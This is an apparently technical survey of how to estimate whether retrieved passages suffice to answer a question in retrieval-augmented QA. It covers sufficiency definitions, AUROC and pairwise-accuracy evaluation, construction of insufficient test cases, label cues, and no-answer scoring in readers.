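# Estimating whether retrieved passages contain an answer in open-domain question answering

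## What it means for passages to contain an answer

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of text, such as Wikipedia, without being told which document contains the answer. Most systems have two components. A retriever selects a few passages for a given question, and a reader, today usually a large language model, uses them to answer it. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) described such a system, DrQA, with a Document Retriever that found Wikipedia articles and a Document Reader that looked for the answer in them. When the reader is a model that writes free text, the approach is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

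Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, write the whole pipeline as one score. For a question q, a passage b and a span of text s inside that passage,

S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q),

and the system outputs the span with the highest total. Their version of English Wikipedia has over 13 million passages with more than 2,000 candidate spans each, and some span always comes out on top. The formula has no outcome that means "the answer is not here".

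The retriever on its own has the same gap. A web cache reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page, but a semantic search always returns its top k passages, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, point out. Nor does the size of the retrieval score settle the matter. Lee and colleagues first train their retriever to pick the right passage out of a batch, with probability

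P(b | q) = exp S_retr(b, q) / Σ exp S_retr(b′, q),

where the sum runs over the passages b′ in the batch. Add the same constant to every score for one question and these probabilities do not move. Training of this kind teaches the retriever which passage is better than the others, and leaves open what score would mean that the collection holds an answer at all.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" and a collection of three passages: d1 (Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*), d2 (Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969) and d3 (*Parasite* won an award in 2019). A good retriever with room for two passages returns d1 and d2. If d2 is removed from the collection, the same retriever returns d1 and d3, in the same format and with no warning. The reader then has the right film, the right director and a year, 2019, that looks like an answer but is wrong.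 The task is to tell these two passage sets apart without the gold answer (the one a dataset records as correct), because there isn't one in actual use.

### Four definitions

The simplest working definition is that passages contain the answer if the gold answer's string appears in them. DrQA's retriever was scored by the share of questions for which an answer string appeared in at least one of the top five pages. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, built a large dataset of trivia questions on the same assumption, then had a person check it on 986 questions with Wikipedia documents and 1,345 with web pages. The documents contained an answer for 79.7% and 75.4% of these questions, respectively.

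The remaining fifth or quarter are cases like d2 on its own. It contains "1969", but someone who reads only d2 cannot tell that Bong is connected to *Parasite*. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the match is more clearly accidental. The question asks how many districts Alabama has, and the answer, "seven", also appears in a passage listing Alabama as one of seven states that tax food at the full rate. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, 2021) examines 20 questions for which a top-three passage contained the gold string. For six of them, the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer, though 30% is a rough figure given the small sample. The error rate also depends on how the documents are found. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports a manual check of 300 documents that an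 automatic pipeline had picked because they mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Relevance is an even looser standard. Both d1 and d3 are about the film in the question, but neither gives the birth year. Relevance also fails in the opposite direction when a system grades passages one at a time, because d1 and d2 answer the question only together. "Containing an answer" therefore has to be a property of the whole passage set. This matters most for multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more passages.

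Entailment repairs both faults. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement s attributable to a set of sources P if a generic hearer would affirm, with some chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The hearer may reason from the sources, so a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 at the release. To apply the test here, one turns the question and the gold answer into a sentence, such as "*Parasite*'s director was born in 1969". Passages d1 and d2 together support this sentence, but d2 alone does not. The test does not check whether the source is true, which the paper leaves to other measures. Its drawback here is that someone has to supply s.

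*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency without reference to a gold answer. A question Q and a context C (the passage set) have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. Passages that entail the gold answer are therefore sufficient, but sufficient passages may instead support a different answer.

| Passages given to the reader | "1969" appears | Gold answer entailed | Relevant | Sufficient |
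|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 and d2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| d1 and d3 | no | no | yes | no |
| d2 alone | yes | no | yes | no |
| d1 and a passage dating Bong's birth to 1959 | no | no | yes | yes |

Joren and colleagues compared the definitions on 115 deliberately hard question-context pairs that people had labeled for sufficiency. Of the contexts with a gold answer string, 87.0% were sufficient, and the string test found 75.8% of all the sufficient ones. An entailment model was stricter. Of the contexts it accepted, 93.8% were sufficient, and it found 72.6% of all the sufficient ones. Some of its misses may be the model's own mistakes, but the pattern matches the definitions, which predict that entailment will rarely accept an insufficient context and will miss some sufficient ones.

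### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues explain the word "plausible" in the definition partly by answer type. For example, a question about a birthplace needs a location as its answer. If this is read loosely, d1 and d3 would qualify, since 2019 is a year. Their informal statement is stricter. It requires all the information necessary for a definitive answer and counts incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient. Only the stricter reading is usable. Under it, a passage set is sufficient, and the question is answerable from that set, when a definite answer can be derived from it.

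They add three remarks on hard cases. In multi-hop questions, the person judging may combine facts, in up to four steps in the usual benchmarks, but may not invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born. The context does show this if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. By the same rule, d1 and d2 together are sufficient because both contain the name Bong Joon-ho.

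An ambiguous question is answerable if the context both separates its possible meanings and answers the one intended. For example, if the question is what sport Mia plays, a context that describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball is sufficient, since it has an answer for whichever Mia the person meant. The reader still can't tell which Mia that is, so this definition makes more sense if the reader may give both answers with their conditions than if it must give only one. Likewise, if there were two films called *Parasite*, passages naming each film's director and his birth year would be sufficient for a question about when the director was born.

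The third case is an ambiguous context. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

That last ruling relies on outside knowledge about railways and oceans, and any definition probably has to rely on some. Rashkin and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a passage that lists the running times of three films. Concluding that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy, and people differ in what they know. A film enthusiast might accept d2 alone for the *Parasite* question. A reasonable rule is that background knowledge may help interpret the passages but may not supply the fact the question asks for, or a link on which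 the answer depends. *S2G-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that retrieves in several rounds, uses a strict version of this rule. Its labeling instructions require a labeler who already knows the answer to mark the context insufficient unless the context itself clearly supports that answer.

As the last row of the table shows, d1 and a passage that dates Bong's birth to 1959 are together sufficient, although the answer they yield is false. Joren and colleagues accept this deliberately. An estimator that had to check the answer against the truth would be useless where no gold answer exists, and gold answers are themselves sometimes wrong or out of date. Sufficiency therefore gives no protection against false sources, including passages that someone has edited to support a wrong answer.

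### Three questions that come apart

Whether the passages suffice, whether the reader's answer is right, and whether the model could have answered from its training alone are separate questions, but people often use one as a proxy for another. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention (declining to answer), separates the first two in its notation, using a(x) for how answerable an input is and c(x, y) for the model's confidence in a particular output y. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's failure to use its context from a context that is insufficient.

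Joren and colleagues ran several readers on their labeled pairs, 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient. Their percentages for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correspond to the counts below, with a *Parasite* case to illustrate each cell.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passages sufficient | 52 (from d1 and d2, the reader answers 1969) | 8 (from d1, d2 and d3, the reader picks out 2019) |
| Passages insufficient | 12 (from d1 and d3, the reader recalls 1969) | 8 (from d1 and d3, the reader answers 2019) |

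The model abstained on the other 35 questions, 32 of which had insufficient passages. Among the 80 it answered, correctness was a poor label for whether the passages were sufficient. Of the 64 right answers, 12 came from insufficient passages, and 8 of the 16 wrong answers came from sufficient passages. On three larger benchmarks, where a model labeled sufficiency, Joren and colleagues reported a much higher share of right answers on insufficient passages, 35–62% for the stronger readers.

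Recall from training explains many of the correct answers given on insufficient passages, but apparently not all, since many remained after excluding questions the model could answer without passages. Some questions have a yes or no answer or offer two options, so a guess is often right. In other cases, the passages supply one fact and the model supplies another from training. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages list the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to supply the role. Wrong answers on sufficient passages occur when the model fails to combine the facts, or when the source and the gold answer disagree.

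A model may also abstain on a question it can answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model on questions about well-known people and things, and it got 83.7% right with no passages. When it was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but replied that it lacked information when given off-topic ones. The two conditions had to use different instructions, so the comparison is not exact. The abstentions were still correct about the passages, which lacked the answers, even when the model could have answered from memory. To measure what retrieval adds on questions that models are less likely to have memorized, *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and tested models with and without retrieved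 documents.

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) argue that sufficiency should depend on the model reading the passages. They object that a yes-or-no label groups passage sets missing the one fact the answer depends on with sets missing a fact the model can fill in. They instead sample K answers from a fixed model, grade each against the gold answer, and use the share that are correct to estimate how sufficient the passages are for that model. By this measure, d1 and d3 would be nearly as sufficient as d1 and d2 for a model that can recall Bong's birth year, but not for one that can't.

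This is the better quantity for deciding only whether an answer will probably be right, but it changes whenever someone replaces the reader. It is also the wrong quantity for deciding whether to fetch more documents or whether the system can cite its passages for the answer. Chen and colleagues instead treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages alone, which fits the question of whether the passages contain an answer.

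### From a score to a decision

Most estimators output an answerability score rather than a yes or no. The score is meant to rise with the chance that the passage set is sufficient. The system answers when the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers.

| Question | Score | Passages sufficient | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | right |
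| B | 0.8 | yes | right |
| C | 0.7 | no | wrong |
| D | 0.6 | yes | wrong |
| E | 0.4 | no | right |
| F | 0.2 | no | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers four of the six questions, A to D, for a coverage of 67%, and gets two of them right. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only A and B, both right, and reduces coverage to 33%. Lowering it to 0.3 adds E and raises accuracy on the answered questions from 50% to 60%, because the reader happens to answer E correctly without sufficient passages. A stricter threshold usually increases accuracy and reduces coverage, but the gain in accuracy isn't guaranteed.

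AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If "positive" means sufficient, there are three positives (A, B, D) and three negatives (C, E, F). The score orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, failing only on D against C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If "positive" means correctly answered, the positives are A, B and E, and the same scores order seven pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78. Both definitions appear in the literature, and the survey by Wen and colleagues uses correct answers, so a reported AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

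AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also cannot show whether a threshold is sensible. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a system that kept its threshold at 0.5 would answer no questions.

Pooling unrelated questions can also make a score look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore compare only matched cases, such as one question with and without a needed passage. They report pairwise accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which the sufficient case scores higher (again with ties counting half). Suppose the matched pairs here are A with E, B with F, and D with C. The score ranks two of the three pairs correctly, for a pairwise accuracy of 0.67, well below its 0.89 on the pool.

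## Building labelled cases to test an estimator

Measuring AUROC or pairwise accuracy requires cases already labeled as sufficient or insufficient. Sufficient cases are plentiful because most question answering datasets pair each question with a passage that answers it. Insufficient cases must come from elsewhere, and their source determines what the test measures. If the insufficient case for "When was Parasite's director born?" is a passage about volcanoes, a score that only checks whether any passage mentions the film will always distinguish it from the pair d1 and d2. But that score can't distinguish d1 and d2 from d1 and d3, an insufficient case much closer to what a retriever returns when it fails.

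### Near misses written by people

The first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD, 2016) paired every question with a Wikipedia paragraph that contained its answer. A model could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs to create SQuAD 2.0.

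Each new question had to be relevant to a paragraph that does not answer it, because otherwise a count of shared words would be enough to show that the question was unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning something of the type the question asks for. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Crowdworkers wrote up to five such questions per paragraph, with the existing answerable questions in view so that the new ones would resemble them. About half of the wrong answers that models and people gave to unanswerable questions were exactly the plausible answer.

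Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name, number or date swapped | The text gives a forecast from a third report, and the question asks about the fourth | 21% |
| Antonym | The text says an extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks which extinction made them decline | 20% |
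| Mutually exclusive wording | The text says a broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Negation | The text says pharmacies outsource some work, and the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Impossible condition | The text says an army left a city and came back, and the question asks when it left for good | 4% |
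| Other gaps | The text says which bacterium caused the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | 7% |

The last row is label noise. Roughly 7% of the questions that the dataset marks as unanswerable do have an answer in the paragraph.

To test whether having people write unanswerable questions was worth the effort, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same readers with two kinds of automatic negatives. One kind pairs a question with another paragraph from the same article that shares its distinctive words. The other edits an answerable question by rule, for instance by replacing a name or inserting an antonym. They measured F1, the word overlap between the reader's answer and the recorded one. On an unanswerable question, a reader gets full marks for abstaining and zero for answering. The best reader scored 83.0 with the mismatched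 paragraphs and 89.6 with the rule-edited questions, but 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, so even the harder automatic set was 15.4 points easier. The gap comes from the negatives, because the answerable test questions were the same throughout.

### Substitution, deletion and question swap

SQuAD 2.0 changes the question and keeps the paragraph, whereas in a retrieval failure the question stays the same and the needed passage is missing. Chen and colleagues use both kinds of change, each applied to a case where the passages were sufficient to answer the question.

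| Construction | Question | Passages | What is missing | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sufficient) | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | d1 and d2 | nothing | |
| Deletion | same | d1 | birth year | number of passages |
| Substitution | same | d1 and d3 | birth year | content of the passages |
| Question swap | Where was *Parasite*'s director born? | d1 and d2 | birthplace | wording of the question |

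They mainly use substitution because it keeps the number of passages equal. They apply it to HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions over Wikipedia. For each question, they replace one required passage with a distractor, a passage that lacks the needed fact. In one version, the distractor comes from an unrelated question. In another, its title shares a word with the removed passage's title. They then shuffle the passages so that the distractor can't be identified by its position.

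A swap of this kind can fail if another passage happens to state the missing fact. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) guard against this in *MuSiQue*. Their questions chain together two to four simpler ones, and each comes with 20 paragraphs. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). To make an insufficient twin, they pick one of the simpler questions at random and rebuild the 20 paragraphs so that none contains its answer. If they pick the first, no paragraph may contain "Sam Nujoma". One author judged 50 random cases and agreed with the label on 45. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

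The question also has to depend on the removed fact. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Its passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without learning who wrote the book. Trivedi and colleagues calculate when such a shortcut beats proper reasoning. If a model gets each of k steps right independently with probability p, it gets them all right with probability p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 3, that is 0.73, so a model that can skip to the last step and get it right with probability r = 0.8 does better by skipping. To keep r low, they hid the earlier answer from each follow-up question and discarded the question if trained models could still answer it, which left only 26.5% of the follow-up questions.

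Deleting passages is the most direct way to create a gap, but it also shrinks the set, so an estimator could label sets insufficient from their size alone. Chen and colleagues therefore take their deletion cases from a dataset whose sets already range from one passage to 120. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent 15 news timelines of ten events each, with fictional people and organizations, so that no reader model could know the facts from training. Each event has 20 to 30 one-sentence facts, and each article reports some of them. Every question comes with a list of the facts it needs, so leaving out all the articles that report one of those facts makes the set insufficient.

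Labels assigned this way are only as reliable as the lists of facts behind them. Glockner and colleagues dropped 42.5% of their answerable questions because the model that wrote the questions could not answer them from the listed facts alone. On 350 of the remaining cases, the majority vote of three annotators matched the label 94% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, which suggests that these cases are hard for people too. Using invented facts also does not prevent a model from guessing correctly. Given four answer options and no articles, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly on 53.6% of the multi-hop questions, where chance is 25%. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaway in the questions or options, but suspect that the machine-written text is partly predictable.

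Which fact is missing also matters. In the *Parasite* set, removing d2 removes the answer, while removing d1 leaves "1969" in place but removes the bridge, the fact that connects the film to Bong. In a 2025 comparison by Glockner and colleagues, seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble detecting missing bridges. In 70–91% of their errors on these cases, the models gave the answer that the full set would have supported. A test set that only removes the passage with the answer string will therefore make an estimator look better than it is.

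Chen and colleagues use SQuAD 2.0 and a new set built from Wikipedia articles created after July 2026 for question swaps. For each passage in the new set, a language model writes one answerable question and up to two unanswerable ones, for example by replacing a name with one the passage does not contain. An automatic check confirms that the new name is absent.

### Cues that reveal the label

Any difference between the two sides besides sufficiency is a cue that can inflate a score. Chen and colleagues look for cues by treating each one as an estimator and recording its pairwise accuracy. On SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs, the share of the question's words that appear in the paragraph has a pairwise accuracy of 0.993 when the unanswerable questions are unrelated, and 0.573 when they are the written near misses. A researcher who used only unrelated questions could report nearly perfect accuracy for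 an estimator that only counts shared words.

The table gives the results for four other cues. "Lowest word coverage" is the smallest share of the question's words found in any one passage, with rare words given more weight. The two classifiers are simple word-based models, one trained on the question alone and the other on the passages alone. Where there are two numbers, the second is the result after adding the same 20 passages to both sides. A value of 0.5 means the cue is uninformative, and a value well below 0.5 means it works in reverse.

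| Dataset | Passage count | Question alone | Lowest word coverage | Passages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.577 → 0.535 | 0.500 → 0.484 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.939 → 0.544 | 0.500 → 0.490 |
| HotpotQA | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.941 → 0.510 | 0.763 → 0.743 |
| MuSiQue | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.524 → 0.502 | 0.759 → 0.768 |
| NeoQA | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.489 → 0.500 | 0.568 → 0.515 |
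| IIRC | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.248 → 0.500 | 0.839 → 0.665 |

The 0.891 for passage count is the most troubling result here, because IIRC has unusually natural questions. For *IIRC*, Ferguson, Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to read a Wikipedia paragraph and write questions that they expected the linked articles to answer. The writers saw the titles of those articles but not their text, and about 30% of the questions turned out to be unanswerable. One question was who was mayor of New York when a certain ship changed routes, but the linked page names only the current mayor. Other workers then marked the text needed to answer each answerable question. Unanswerable questions had no such text to mark, so an evidence set built from the marked text will usually be smaller for them, which probably explains why counting passages works so well.

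IIRC's questions are realistic because their writers couldn't see the answers, but their wording, too, contains cues to whether they are answerable. Ferguson and colleagues note that questions about a particular past year are more often unanswerable, since Wikipedia tends to give current figures.

Adding the same passages to both sides of a pair removes some cues but leaves others. In HotpotQA, the typical distractor contains 4.6% of the question's weighted words, against 44.8% for the passage it replaces, so it is easy to find by looking for the lowest word coverage. When the same 20 passages are added to both sides, one of them usually has the lowest coverage, and 97.9% of the pairs tie. But the distractor is still there, and a classifier that reads only the passages scores almost as well as before, or slightly better on MuSiQue.

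Another remedy is to keep only pairs that match on a cue, though this controls just one cue at a time. Chen and colleagues selected 832 NeoQA pairs with the same number of annotated supporting passages on both sides. In 831 of them, the sufficient side had fewer passages overall. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged sufficiency with a yes or no scored 0.500 on all the NeoQA pairs but 0.112 on these 832, which suggests that it was favoring larger sets. RINSE, the scorer they propose, fell from 0.773 to 0.644.

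### Scoring within matched groups

Pairwise accuracy also works when one example yields several cases of each kind. If group g, built from one example, has n⁺ sufficient and n⁻ insufficient cases, each sufficient case i meets each insufficient case j in the group, and

pairwise accuracy = Σ_g Σ_(i,j) [1(s_i > s_j) + ½ · 1(s_i = s_j)] / Σ_g n⁺_g n⁻_g,

where s is the score and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the AUROC inside each group, averaged with more weight on groups that have more pairs.

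Pooling unrelated questions can even hide a score's complete failure to assess the passages. Suppose ten questions are about a famous film and ten are about an obscure one. Nine of the questions about the famous film have sufficient passages, but only one of those about the obscure film does. A score based only on how well documented each film is gives 0.9 to every question about the famous film and 0.2 to every question about the obscure one. Pooling all 20 questions yields 100 comparisons between a sufficient and an insufficient case. The score ranks the sufficient case higher in 81, ties in 18 and ranks it lower in one, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within each film, every comparison is a tie, so the score's pairwise accuracy is 0.50.

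Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across questions. Suppose the sufficient and insufficient sets score 0.9 and 0.7 for one question, and 0.4 and 0.2 for another. Pairwise accuracy is perfect, yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts an insufficient set and rejects a sufficient one. A system in use applies one threshold to unrelated questions, so its builders also need to test the estimator on a realistic mix of cases pooled across questions.

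MuSiQue uses a stricter pairwise rule for systems that output a decision. A system scores zero on a pair if it misjudges sufficiency in either case. Always answering "sufficient" therefore scores zero, though it would be right half the time if cases were scored individually.

Wrong labels limit the pairwise accuracy an estimator can reach. If 7% of the cases labelled insufficient are really sufficient, even a perfect estimator will do no better than chance on the pairs that contain them. With one pair per case, its accuracy would be about 0.965. Differences of a point or two between good estimators may then mean little. The measured accuracy is also uncertain, and Chen and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups, because cases in one group share a question or a passage.

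### Cases that arise naturally

Constructed cases let researchers control what differs, but no retriever produced them. Chen and colleagues also ran two retrievers on the same questions, one that matches words and one that compares learned vectors, and kept 3,149 pairs in which only one of the two had found all the annotated supporting passages. Each set has five passages, so counting them doesn't help identify the complete set, but knowing which retriever produced each set does. Always choosing the vector-based retriever's set scores 0.796 on HotpotQA and 0.340 on MuSiQue. The labels are also less certain than in MuSiQue, because a passage that nobody annotated may supply the missing fact.

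Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with a Wikipedia page for each, includes many questions that annotators marked as having no answer on the page. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined 450 of these to find out why. The right-hand column shows how often a strong reader model of the time wrongly treated such questions as answerable.

| Reason for "no answer" | Share | Reader's error rate |
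|---|---|---|
| The question is unclear or ill-formed | 38% | 7.2% |
| The page lacks a simple fact | 25% | 24.1% |
| The question needs a long explanation that no one paragraph gives | 20% | 22.9% |
| The annotators missed an answer on the page | 8% | 48.6% |
| The answer needs several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 18.5% |
| The question has a false premise | 3% | 14.3% |

Only the second row clearly consists of passages that lack the answer. The largest group reflects the question more than the passages, and the reader handled it best, so it raises the overall accuracy. Some of the reader's "errors" in the fourth row were correct answers. In the fifth row, some passages may be sufficient if several paragraphs are considered together. In TyDi QA, a similar dataset in other languages, missing simple facts accounted for 50–74% of the unanswerable questions in the five languages examined, so the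 same "no answer" label means something different there.

Here too, the question's wording alone partly predicts the label. A classifier that saw only the question was 72.7% accurate on Natural Questions and 63.0% accurate on SQuAD 2.0, while always choosing the more common label would give 58.9% and 50.0%. A reader model that also saw the text reached 94.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 82.5% on Natural Questions. By then, deliberate near misses in one short paragraph were easier to judge than natural questions over a whole page. Real failures can still look like near misses. For "who sang the song angel of my life", the dataset supplied a page about the Billy Joel song "My Life", and the reader model answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence.

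### What readers learn from easy negatives

The choice of insufficient cases affects training in the same way. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained T5-XL, a text-generating model, on Natural Questions. They paired each question with either the passage that answers it or a random passage, for which the correct output was "unanswerable". They then tested the model on random passages and on two kinds of short excerpt written by ChatGPT. One kind discussed the question without giving the answer, and the other mentioned the answer in an unrelated setting. For a question about who plays King Joffrey, the first kind of excerpt praises the actor's performance without naming him, and the second describes Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin.

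The model abstained on 98.0% of the random passages, 68.1% of the excerpts that mentioned the answer, and 1.1% of those that discussed the question. It had apparently learned to detect a change of topic. After Abdumalikov and colleagues added the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data, the rates rose to 98.3%, 100% and 99.9%.

The evidence of failure is convincing, because the 98.0% rate would have looked excellent if random passages had been the only test. It is harder to judge how much the repair helped, because ChatGPT wrote all the difficult excerpts from fixed instructions, and they are only a sentence or two long, while retrieved passages are longer and more varied. The rates also cover only text without an answer, so a reader that always abstained would score 100%.

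### Labeling the text that the reader receives

Systems often cut down retrieved passages before passing them to the reader, a step called packing. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) measured the effect of packing on HotpotQA questions with a budget of 160 tokens (word pieces). Even when all the annotated passages were among the top five retrieved, the answer string was missing from the packed text 27% of the time. The reader's answer exactly matched the gold answer in 50% of cases when the string survived, compared with 11% when it did not. Labeling these cases by what was retrieved would mark them all as sufficient, so an estimator that correctly detected a missing answer would be scored as wrong.

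The 27% is not a general rate, because it comes from a very tight budget of 160 tokens and pools 7,739 results in which the same question appears several times under different packing methods. Because Bala checks only for the answer string, a minority of the losses are paraphrased answers, and a packed text that keeps the string but loses the bridge counts as intact. The true share of sufficient sets that packing made insufficient could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

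The same mismatch can arise without a packing step. TyDi QA removes tables and fact boxes from Wikipedia pages, and Asai and Choi found that these held the answer for 17–43% of the questions with missing simple facts, depending on the language. For those questions, "no answer" is correct for the stripped text but wrong for the full page. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, one method accepted only 4,096 tokens, so it was given a shortened version of 13,080 of the 17,572 NeoQA cases. Its scores on NeoQA are therefore partly a result of the missing text.

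### A checklist for a test set

1. Write down the rule for sufficiency before labeling, including what background knowledge a judge may use and whether several passages may count together.
2. Give each sufficient case an insufficient twin with the same question or the same passages. Use more than one construction, and report each separately.
3. For multi-hop questions, remove the bridge in some cases and the answer in others. Search the remaining passages for another statement of the missing fact.
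4. Run the trivial scores first: passage count, word overlap, a classifier on the question alone and one on the passages alone. If any of them does well, rebuild the cases or report its result beside the estimator's.
5. Have people check a random sample of both labels against the full passage set. A few hundred cases are better than 50, which leave the error rate very uncertain.
6. Report pairwise accuracy within groups, and a pooled result on a realistic mix of questions if the system will use a single threshold.
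7. Include failures from the retriever that the system will actually use. Set aside unclear questions and false premises, or score them separately.
8. If the estimator needs training, test it on at least one kind of insufficient case that it has not seen.
9. Save the exact text that the reader receives, after any packing or truncation, and attach the label to that text.

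## Having the reader report that there is no answer

The reader is the obvious first estimator to try on such cases, because it already takes the question and the passages as input. An extractive reader, which answers by copying a span of text, can learn a separate score for "no answer". A language model that writes its own answer can follow an instruction to say when the passages don't contain one.

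### A score for "no answer"

An extractive reader gives each word i in a paragraph a score s_i for starting the answer and a score g_i for ending it. A span from word i to word j scores s_i + g_j, and a softmax turns the span scores into probabilities that add up to 1. As with the retriever, these probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so training doesn't set a minimum score for a span to count as an answer.

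Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, showed that comparing these raw scores across paragraphs can favor a wrong answer. For the question "How many tree species are in the rainforest?", their reader found the right figure, 1,100, in one paragraph but gave a higher score to "1,160,000", an area of rainforest in square miles, in another. They suggest that a reader trained only on paragraphs with answers learns to pick a phrase of the right type, which works well only when the paragraph is certain to contain an answer.

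One of the remedies they tried adds a further score, z, for "no answer" to the same softmax:

P(no answer) = e^z / (e^z + Σ_i Σ_j e^(s_i + g_j)).

The training data includes paragraphs without an answer. The loss is −log P(no answer) for those paragraphs and −log P(correct span) for the others. A small network computes z, the no-answer score, from three weighted summaries of the paragraph, two of which give more weight to words that the reader scores higher as the start or end of an answer. Because z competes with the span scores, raising every span score by a constant now lowers P(no answer), so the size of the scores affects the prediction.

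BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, simplified the idea. It treats "no answer" as one more span, which starts and ends at a marker at the beginning of the input. The score of that span is the null score, and the reader answers only if

s_best > s_null + t,

where s_best is the score of the best real span and t is an adjustable threshold.

Suppose the best span scores 7.1 and the null score is 6.4. With t = 0 the system answers, because 7.1 is more than 6.4, but with t = 1 it abstains, because 7.1 is less than 6.4 + 1 = 7.4. If these were the only two outcomes, the no-answer probability would be e^6.4 / (e^6.4 + e^7.1), or 0.33.

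That last figure depends on ignoring the other spans. Suppose the text also contains 100 weak candidates that score 4.0 each. The full softmax then gives "no answer" a probability of only 0.08, although none of these candidates is a better answer. BERT's rule avoids this problem by comparing the null score with the best span's score alone. IRRR, a 2020 system that retrieves in several rounds, decides when to stop retrieving with a closely related quantity, the log-likelihood ratio between the best answer and "no answer". In the two-outcome example, this ratio is log(0.67/0.33), or 0.7, the same as the difference between the two scores.

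### Choosing the threshold on development data

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three readers that produce a no-answer score when they released SQuAD 2.0 in 2018. The best, a version of Clark and Gardner's reader, scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, since 48.9% of the test questions have no answer. The same design had scored 85.8 on the first version of SQuAD, where every question has an answer.

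Rajpurkar and colleagues had their readers abstain when the no-answer probability passed a threshold chosen to maximize F1 on the development questions. This did slightly better than taking whichever outcome the reader gave the higher probability. They suggest this was because about a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of the development and test questions.

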